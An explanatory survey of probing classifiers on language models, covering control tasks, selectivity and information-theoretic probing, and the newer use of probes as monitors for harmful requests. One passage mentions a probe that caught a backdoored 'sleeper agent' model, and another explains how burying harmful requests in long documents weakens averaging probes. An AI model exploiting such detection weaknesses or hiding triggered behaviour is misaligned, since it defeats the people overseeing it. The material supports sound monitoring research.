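# From what a representation encodes to what a classifier catches: the change of goal in probing language models

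## What a probe is and the two questions asked of it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from the internal activations of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. A language model such as BERT or Llama splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations, also called its representation of the text. A probe might use them to predict whether a word is a verb or whether a message asks for help with a crime.

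Researchers in natural-language processing began using probes in the mid-2010s to find out what information a network's vectors hold. Companies that run large language models now also use probes to catch dangerous requests while people are using the model. The code can be the same few lines in both cases, but people draw different conclusions from the results, and those conclusions need different checks.

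### How to make a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for requests to break into other people's computers. The researcher starts with texts labeled 1 for such a request and 0 for anything else. They freeze the model, so its weights stay fixed, then run every text through it and save the vectors from one layer. If the label belongs to a single word, as part of speech does, the probe can read that word's vector directly. If it belongs to a whole text, the researcher must turn many token vectors into one score. The simplest way is to average the vectors. Other designs read only the last token, or score every token and keep the highest score.

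Next comes the classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to raise *p* for texts with label 1 and lower it for the rest. The probe has 769 parameters for the base version of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), point out that this fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. They also block the probe's training signal from reaching the network, because it would change the representations being measured. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out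 of training, because a classifier with hundreds of weights can fit its training examples by luck.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to separate clean problems from ones with a corrupted value, follows a common routine. It fits a logistic regression at every layer and tests each by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four. It then picks the layer with the best average score.

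Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, divides this procedure into parts. An original model, trained on its own data for its own task, produces a representation at some layer. A probing classifier maps that representation to a property, using labels from a separate probing dataset. In Belinkov's example, the original model judges the sentiment of a text, while the probe predicts parts of speech from the model's intermediate layers. The probe's score depends on all of these parts. Belinkov gives a hypothetical score of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without a comparison. The two uses of probes call for different comparisons.

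### Comparing layers and models

An encoding claim is the claim that a representation contains information about a property. To test one, a researcher usually keeps the label and the kind of probe fixed and changes the representation given to the probe. Alain and Bengio put probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and used each one to predict the class of the image. The error fell almost steadily from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer they list. At deeper layers, the class is easier for a linear classifier to extract, but these layers cannot hold more information about it, because each layer computes its output from the one before it.

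*Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), the paper that introduced the language model ELMo, applies the same design to language. A linear classifier that read ELMo's first layer got the part of speech right for 97.3% of words, and one that read the second layer for 96.8%. For CoVe, a set of vectors from a translation model, the figures were 93.3% and 92.8%. When the authors tested for word sense with a nearest-neighbour method, the second layer scored higher. They concluded that ELMo represents syntax better in its lower layer and meaning better in its upper one. Their argument assumes that the linear classifier adds so little capacity of its own that its score directly tests the vectors. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), tested that assumption with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise.

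A poor score can also be informative. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) assume that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property, or not in a useful way. One property they tested was sentence length, sorted into eight bins, where always guessing the most common bin gives about 20% accuracy. Classifiers reached 82% to 87% with vectors from a recurrent network, and 45% to 65% with plain averages of word vectors, which Adi and colleagues had not expected to encode length at all. The averages did so mainly because a vector tends to get shorter as more words are averaged into it. Nobody needs a classifier to guess sentence length, so this one was useful only for what it revealed about the vectors.

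### Comparing probes and test sets

A detection claim is the claim that a classifier flags a behaviour or a kind of input with known error rates. The model is fixed in advance, because it is the one already answering users, and it computes the activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. They compared six ways of combining the token vectors, on six datasets from outside sources. They also compared the probes with language models that they had prompted or fine-tuned for the same job.

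McKenzie and colleagues compared layers and used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80. They did this to fix a setting before their main comparison, whereas in the ELMo study the difference between layers was the result.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the older kind of comparison. A probing configuration consists of a task, an encoder (the model and layer that produce the vectors) and a classifier. Researchers compare two configurations on the same task and normally change only the encoder or only the classifier, so that any difference in their results has one possible cause. These differences can be small. When the task was to tell past from present tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to distinguish BERT reliably from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

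In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues also list how probing classifiers differ from ordinary ones. A probing classifier should measure how easy a property is to decode, whereas an ordinary classifier should perform well both in the experiment and in the real world. Probes are usually much smaller, because a large probe might learn the task by itself and spoil the measurement. An ordinary classifier needs abundant data to work beyond the conditions of the experiment, while a probing dataset should be a set of targeted test cases, like the tests programmers write for software.

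Judged by that list, a detection probe has the same aims and data needs as an ordinary classifier. It is small like the older probes, but for a different reason. McKenzie and colleagues want a detector that takes little computation, and they estimate that probes use about a million times less than language-model monitors.

One logistic regression for break-in requests can serve both purposes:

| | Encoding question | Detection question |
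|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The label | The model |
| What the researcher varies | Layers or models | Probe designs and test sets |
| What a poor score at an early layer means | The property is hard to read there | Use another layer |
| What the conclusion is about | The representation | The probe |
| What happens to the probe afterwards | It has done its work | It goes into service |

### How to score a detector

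The encoding studies above usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers. Detection studies use a few other measures, explained here with ten invented texts. Five ask for help with a break-in or data theft, five are harmless, and an imaginary probe has given each text a score.

| Text | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program that steals saved passwords | Yes | 0.95 |
| Get me into my ex's email | Yes | 0.90 |
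| Check my own server for weak passwords | No | 0.80 |
| Build a copy of this bank's login page to collect passwords | Yes | 0.75 |
| Hide my spyware from the virus scanner | Yes | 0.60 |
| What does a firewall do? | No | 0.40 |
| Finish this script for my neighbour's router | Yes | 0.30 |
| Why does my sorting function crash? | No | 0.25 |
| Summarise these meeting notes | No | 0.15 |
| Suggest a pasta recipe | No | 0.05 |

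An operator has to choose a threshold to act on these scores. At 0.5, the probe flags four of the five harmful texts, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%. It also flags the server check, one of the five harmless texts, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false positive, but the probe then flags only two of the harmful texts, a TPR of 40%. A threshold together with its TPR and FPR is called an operating point.

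AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", involves no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = Pr[score(positive) > score(negative)]

The ten texts form 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

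Detection studies often report the TPR at a fixed low FPR. At an FPR of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Five harmless texts are too few to measure performance at a 1% FPR, because a single false positive among them gives an FPR of 20%.

All these numbers depend on the texts used to compute them. Test data is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one. A change of source is called a distribution shift. Suppose the model and probe stay the same, but the five harmful requests now appear deep inside long documents. A probe that averages over tokens mixes each request with pages of harmless text. If this lowers every harmful score by 0.3 and the harmless texts keep their scores, the TPR at the old threshold of 0.5 falls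 from 80% to 40%, and the AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.60.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about shifts of this kind. It describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers set the score threshold using validation data, and when a prompt scores above it, the system can intervene instead of simply continuing its answer. All their test sets differ from the training and validation data. Some contain long documents or automatically generated attacks, neither of which appeared in the training data.

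### From 2015 to 2026

Belinkov traces the method to 2015. That year, Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* compared six kinds of word embedding (one fixed vector per word) by how well a linear classifier could predict part of speech, case or tense from them. Studies of sentence vectors followed in 2016, and between 2018 and 2021 researchers turned to ELMo and BERT. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, from parts of speech up to coreference, the matching of words that refer to the same thing. From 2022 researchers trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,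 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the probe reached an AUROC above 99% although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. By January 2026 Google was running probes in public versions of Gemini, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes work at Anthropic that combines linear probes with separate classifiers as a safeguard. The older use continues, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls linear probes a standard tool for studying whether networks represent concepts, while mentioning the monitoring of toxicity, truthfulness and deception as a growing second use.

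People who work with probes disagree about what a good score shows. Hewitt and Liang hold that a good score reflects the representation only if the same kind of probe does badly on random labels. Others measure, in bits, either how much information the representation carries about the label or how long a message must be to transmit the labels using the representation. Some researchers take accurate detection as evidence of what the model itself knows. People who build monitors judge a probe by its errors on new data. Barez and colleagues accept probes for showing that information is present and for early triage, but they consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe results.

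## The encoding view and its test of selectivity

Researchers who make encoding claims have to ask whether a good score is due to the representation or to the probe.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Liang's work, explains the worry by comparing a language model to a camera. Someone can train a neural network to sort a camera's photographs by what they show, but that wouldn't show that the camera had learned to classify images. Likewise, if a language model's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a complex enough probe can find any property in them that it could have found in the sentence itself.

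### What early authors concluded from a score

Belinkov collects early papers' statements about what good and bad scores mean. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained part-of-speech classifiers on the activations of translation models and used the classifiers' quality as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) wrote that if a classifier can predict a sentence's tense, the model is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates".

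In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) went further by using probes to study how a network works. They trained small recurrent networks on spelled-out sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). A network could solve these by working out each bracket separately and storing the intermediate results, or by keeping a running total. The two strategies require different numbers in memory at each step, so they trained classifiers to predict those numbers from the network's activations. The results fitted the running total better. They also treated a classifier's failure as evidence, writing that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

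Belinkov objects that words such as "quality" and "readability" often appear in this literature without precise definitions. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear classifiers for this reason, arguing that a more complex classifier might pick up features the network does not use.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* replaces the loose claim that a representation encodes a property with one that researchers can test. The representation must have features that a particular family of probes, given a particular training method and dataset, can use to predict the property. The predictions must hold on new examples and be better than those from a baseline representation.

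### What the baselines rule out

The simplest baseline always gives the most common answer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained a logistic regression on activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing. It was right 81.21% of the time, only 2.88 percentage points more often than the baseline, which was right 78.33% of the time.

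A stronger baseline for parts of speech gives each word the tag it most often had in the training data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this gets 89.9% of tags right on newspaper text. A probe that scores 90% on that text may only be recognising each word and giving it its usual tag.

Comparing a model with fixed word vectors shows how much of a score comes from context. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) compared the full ELMo model with its own context-free word vectors. It reports F1, a score that falls both when a classifier misses labels and when it assigns wrong ones. With context, F1 rose from 90.4 to 96.7 for part of speech, and from 55.7 to 77.8 for the relation between two phrases, such as cause and effect. On a set of hard pronouns, context did not help (54.3 without it,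 53.5 with it).

Even a network that has learned nothing can help a probe if it mixes the vectors of neighbouring words, because this gives the probe information about context. Researchers therefore also train probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Zhang and Bowman did this with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Probes on the untrained copy reached about 93.7% accuracy on part of speech, against 97.0% for the best trained model. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained copy fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% for the most-frequent-tag rule with the same data, while the trained model still reached 94.8%.

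Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags. To check, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single vector. The classifiers did better with vectors from the untrained networks than with those from any trained one, which supports Zhang and Bowman's explanation.

On some tasks, training the model barely improves the classifier's accuracy. Conneau and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in a sentence with another and used a classifier to detect whether the sentence had been altered. With one architecture, the classifier scored 73.3% on an untrained network and at most 73.6% on trained ones, where guessing gives 50%. A reader who saw only the 73.6% might have concluded that training taught the network which words make sense together.

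Comparison with a random model shows what training has added to the representation. It does not directly measure how much the probe can do by memorising, a problem Adi and colleagues had already encountered in 2016. They trained classifiers to tell whether a given word occurred in a sentence. When they drew the absent words from the whole corpus, the classifiers tended to memorise which words usually had the answer "yes". They fixed this by using only absent words that also served as present words for other sentences. Hewitt and Liang instead set out to measure how much probes memorise.

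### Building a control task

In Hewitt and Liang's main experiment, the real task is to give every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They draw a random tag for each word type, meaning each different word in the corpus. They draw common tags more often, so the random labels are about as unevenly spread as the real ones. Every occurrence of a word then gets that word's random tag, whatever the sentence. They train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with the new labels, and test it on sentences it has not seen.

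Suppose the corpus has three word types, "dogs", "run" and "the", which occur in the phrases "dogs run" and "the run". The random draw assigns "verb" to both "dogs" and "the", and "determiner" to "run".

| Occurrence | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| **dogs** run | noun | verb |
| dogs **run** | verb | determiner |
| **the** run | determiner | verb |
| the **run** | noun | determiner |

The real tag of "run" depends on the phrase, but its control tag is always the same. No rule of grammar connects the control tags, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It has no basis for predicting the control tags of words that were missing from the training data.

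Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a representation identifies only the word, a probe on it can get all four control tags right but only three of the real ones, because it must give "run" the same tag both times. Its selectivity is 75 − 100 = −25 points. If a representation contains only the part of speech, the probe gets all four real tags right. On the control task it gets three right, because it cannot distinguish "dogs" from the noun "run", so its selectivity is +25 points. With a full English vocabulary, thousands of nouns would share one vector and the control score would be far lower.

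Each word keeps the same random tag in training and test sentences, so memorising the tags helps a probe on the test set, as memorising can in the real task. If every occurrence had a fresh random tag, nothing learned in training would help on new sentences, and even a probe with a huge memory would score near chance.

### What Hewitt and Liang found

They trained the probes on ELMo's first-layer vectors for 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles with grammatical annotation. They compared a linear probe with small neural networks that have one or two hidden layers between input and output. Each hidden layer had 1,000 units by default.

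| Part-of-speech probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer one of these probes to another. But the network with 1,000 units could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, though that probe also memorised a lot.

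Dropout was the most popular way to restrain a probe. It switches off a random share of the inputs and hidden units at each training step, which usually stops a classifier from fitting quirks of its training data. Here it slightly lowered the network's selectivity, probably because dropout narrows the gap between training and test scores. Memorising a word's tag doesn't create that gap, because the word keeps the same tag in the test sentences.

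Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped, since the probe needs fewer examples to learn the real tags than to learn thousands of arbitrary ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped only at some settings.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the probes' mistakes and found that the network was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag is singular because the word is part of a company's name. They suspect that the network detected a proper noun and a plural ending separately, then combined the two. If so, the distinction between singular and plural proper nouns came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

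Their second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically, as "the" depends on "dog" in "the dog". For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Since the task involves pairs of words, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which multiplies two vectors together through a table of weights.

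| Dependency probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The choice is harder here, because the more complex probes are clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang think that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. They suggest that researchers who want that information use a network and tune it for selectivity. With stronger weight decay, the network with one hidden layer reached a selectivity of 6.2 at 90.5% accuracy.

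### Comparing layers again

The original ELMo study concluded from probe accuracy that the first layer represents syntax better than the second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with linear probes and added an untrained network that takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
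| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Probing the first layer gives accuracy 0.6 points higher than probing the second, but selectivity 5.4 points lower. The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe may more easily identify the word there and use it to predict the tag. This would explain the higher accuracy even if the first layer does not represent grammar better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* states that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

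The dependency task gives less support, because the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2) and only the network with a hidden layer was more selective on the second.

Selectivity also changes the conclusion drawn from comparing ELMo with the random-model baseline. A probe with one hidden layer tagged parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that on the second layer the probe depended less on recognising words, and so must have used something ELMo had learned.

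### Where the subtraction misleads

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech data in the same way. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran them on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and again found linear probes more selective than networks with a hidden layer. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection (whether a word is plural, past tense and so on). For the lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, selectivity was close to zero, although accuracy in the early layers was 80% to 100%.

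Li and Subramani take the lexeme result as a sign that the high accuracy came mostly from surface correlations. They also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, which could explain part of the difference. Each lexeme also covers only a few word forms, so learning lexemes is close to memorising one label per word. Subtracting a memorisation score from the accuracy on such a task will leave little, however well the model represents lexemes.

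Selectivity can also be higher than the real score, because a control probe can score below zero. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows Pythia, a family of open language models, through training. Some of its probes predict statistics of short word sequences, and no sequence in the test data appears in the training data. The control probe therefore couldn't rely on memorisation, and it did worse than if it had always guessed the average. This made its score negative, so subtracting it raised selectivity above the real score. For two measures of sentence structure, selectivity was negative throughout training, because random labels fixed by word were easier to decode than the true ones. It still rose steadily as the models trained, so its trend was informative, unlike its sign.

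An alternative to control tasks is to test a probe on words that don't occur in its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that its probes need no control task because they are tested this way and each is a single linear layer. Separating the words rules out memorising them, but other cues can remain. Conneau and colleagues used different main verbs for training and testing in their tense task, yet a simple classifier that saw only which words a sentence contained still scored 77.7%. It could use the other verbs, since the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence for 95.2% of the test sentences.

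Control tasks also require inputs that recur, as words do. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, and most labels that safety researchers care about apply to whole texts.

### The objection from prompting

Li, Cotterell and Sachan tried to probe GPT-2 without a separate classifier. They gave the model a sentence followed by the word in question, and placed a set of extra vectors in front of the text. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed and trained only these vectors, so that the model's next-token prediction would be the right tag. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

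| Method | Real tags, trained (%) | Control tags, trained (%) | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, random (%) | Control tags, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting looks like the best method by the random-model test, but it had the lowest selectivity of the three. It had the highest accuracy on the trained model and barely beat the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag on the random one, so the method itself seemed to add almost nothing. Its selectivity was lowest because it also had the highest accuracy on the control task, at 74.48%.

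Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks. The assumption is that any success on random labels comes from the probe, since no model can have learned them in advance. If so, the control score should be the same whatever representation the probe reads. But all three methods did much worse on the control task when GPT-2's weights were random, and prompting fell from 74.48% to 7.66%. GPT-2's training had therefore made the random labels easier to learn.

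This is a sound objection to reading the control score as a measure of the probe alone. It weakens Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers less, because that comparison already assumes that words are easier to identify from some representations than from others. It also doesn't prove that prompting is the better probe, because the extra vectors work through GPT-2's own layers, and randomizing the model's weights disables the probe too. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random model may hinder learning, and they concede that the extra vectors could still learn part of the task.

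Both tests are based on the assumption that a probe which learns a lot by itself is a bad instrument. Belinkov reports a counterargument from information theory that researchers should use the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the representation contains about the property.

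## Mutual information, description length and the dispute over probe complexity

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue for using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat information as a reduction in uncertainty.

### Measuring information with a probe

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a label *T* takes the value *t* with probability *p*(*t*), its entropy is

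H(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Suppose a word is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The entropy of its part of speech is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the word is a noun nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because the guess "noun" is usually right.

The conditional entropy H(*T*|*R*) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the representation *R*. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

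I(*T*;*R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T*|*R*)

In the first example, the mutual information is 1 bit if the vectors always determine the label and 0 if they are independent of it.

To calculate H(*T*|*R*) exactly, a researcher would need the true probability of each label given each vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities, *q*. For each test example, the researcher takes −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, then averages the results. This average is the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(*T*|*R*), and it exceeds the true figure by a term called the KL divergence:

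H_q(*T*|*R*) = H(*T*|*R*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The KL divergence is the average number of bits lost by using the probe's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is never negative, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(*T*;*R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T*|*R*)

Say the label has 1 bit of entropy, and a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits and a deep network 0.2 bits. The linear probe shows that the representation contains at least 0.7 bits of information about the label, and the deep network shows that it contains at least 0.8, which is closer to the true value. Apart from sampling error in the test set, no probe can overestimate the information, so a researcher can safely try bigger probes and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

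Hewitt and Liang distinguish between an informative representation and a probe that has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can only learn the task by using information in the representation.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction with the same equations. A probe's cross-entropy is

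H_q(*T*|*R*) = H(*T*) − I(*T*;*R*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

so it can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Take two representations of a 1-bit label. One contains 0.9 bits about it, but the probe wastes 0.2. The other contains 0.7 bits and the probe wastes none. Both probes have a cross-entropy of 0.3. The lower bound of 0.7 bits is correct for both representations, but it hides the difference between them.

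### Why every layer ends up with the same information

According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, the result of a calculation on *X* cannot contain more information about *T* than *X* does. BERT calculates its vectors from a sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does.

Now suppose that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. Mathematicians call such a function injective. In principle someone could undo it and recover the sentence from the vectors. That recovery is also a calculation, so the sentence cannot contain more information than the vectors. The two amounts must therefore be equal:

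I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = I(*T*; *S*)

Pimentel and colleagues assumed injectivity because it seemed vanishingly unlikely that two sentences would share a vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved injectivity for decoder-only transformers, which include GPT-2 and Llama but not BERT. If such a model starts from random weights and undergoes standard training, different prompts give different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same vector.

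They could even recover the text from the vectors of one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one produces the matching vector, then does the same for each later token in turn. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

This result makes "encodes" nearly useless if the word means "has mutual information with". Every layer of an injective model then encodes everything anyone could work out from the text. The theorem also covers untrained models, so a model with random weights encodes parts of speech as fully as a trained one. Researchers comparing layers or models would know the answer before running an experiment. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and write that, under their definition, the search for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical".

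The result also undermines Hupkes and colleagues' inference that information is missing when accuracy is low. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a property that the text determines, "it is not because the information is missing".

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that the problem is instead the definition. They imagine giving every sentence its own integer, which would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do, even though BERT's vectors are far more useful. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

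The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, though they don't attempt a definition themselves. They doubt that counting a probe's layers would be an adequate measure, since a network with one hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

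### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues also designed a baseline for their estimates. A control task replaces the labels, whereas a control function, *c*, replaces the probe's input. Theirs swaps each BERT vector for a fixed vector that depends only on the word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the swap:

gain = I(*T*;*R*) − I(*T*;*c*(*R*)) = H(*T*|*c*(*R*)) − H(*T*|*R*)

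To estimate it, they trained probes on each kind of input and subtracted one cross-entropy from the other. For each estimate they trained 50 networks of varying depth and width and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages, with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, as the control. One task was part of speech. The other was dependency labelling, which means naming the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. Some of their results, in bits:

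| Task | Label entropy | Uncertainty left with fastText | Uncertainty left with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

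For part of speech, BERT showed a gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, it showed a gain in all eleven, the largest being 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the label entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about syntax than a simple baseline. That percentage makes the contribution of context look small because the word alone already removes most of the uncertainty about the label. In English, BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

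The negative gains cannot be real. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they must contain at least as much information as the word does. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes on BERT were further from the true probabilities than the probes on fastText. So even the best of 50 networks did not estimate mutual information closely enough to rank BERT and fastText correctly.

They also found that the uncertainty about English parts of speech rose from 0.39 to 0.64 bits when they replaced fastText with word vectors that started out random and were trained along with the probe. Both kinds of vector identify the word and nothing else, so in theory they contain the same information. The estimates evidently depend on how easily a network can learn from the vectors, which mutual information was supposed to leave out.

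With perfect probes, the gain would measure how much the rest of a sentence helps determine a word's part of speech, beyond what the word itself reveals. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this would be a fact about the language, not about BERT.

### How far the two controls agree

Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people memorise a great deal when they learn a language. They also dispute the lesson Hewitt and Liang drew from mistakes such as the wrong tag for "Systems". The more complex probe made fewer mistakes overall, so they think a researcher who trusts the simpler one will misjudge the representation more often.

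Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two controls are nearly equivalent. They measure both in cross-entropy and find that the error in each estimate of information is the probe's KL divergence on the real task minus its KL divergence on the control. If the controls are perfectly random, the two errors differ only by terms that depend on the labels and the method of randomising.

Neither original control is perfectly random in this sense. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed control tag, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the tag. The fastText control also keeps the word's identity. The proof therefore applies to idealised versions of both controls.

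The experiments weakly support the claim that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent criteria. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 for English, 0.14 for Spanish and 0.09 for French. They call this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov also describes the criteria as almost equivalent in practice, but with correlations this low, a researcher could easily pick different probes depending on the criterion. Smaller probes and a little weight decay usually did better under both criteria.

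### Sending the labels to Bob

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count the probe's complexity in its score. They imagine that Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe, Alice could use its predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the probe gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, so a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits and a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01. The total is the probe's cross-entropy summed over all the labels. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe. Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways.

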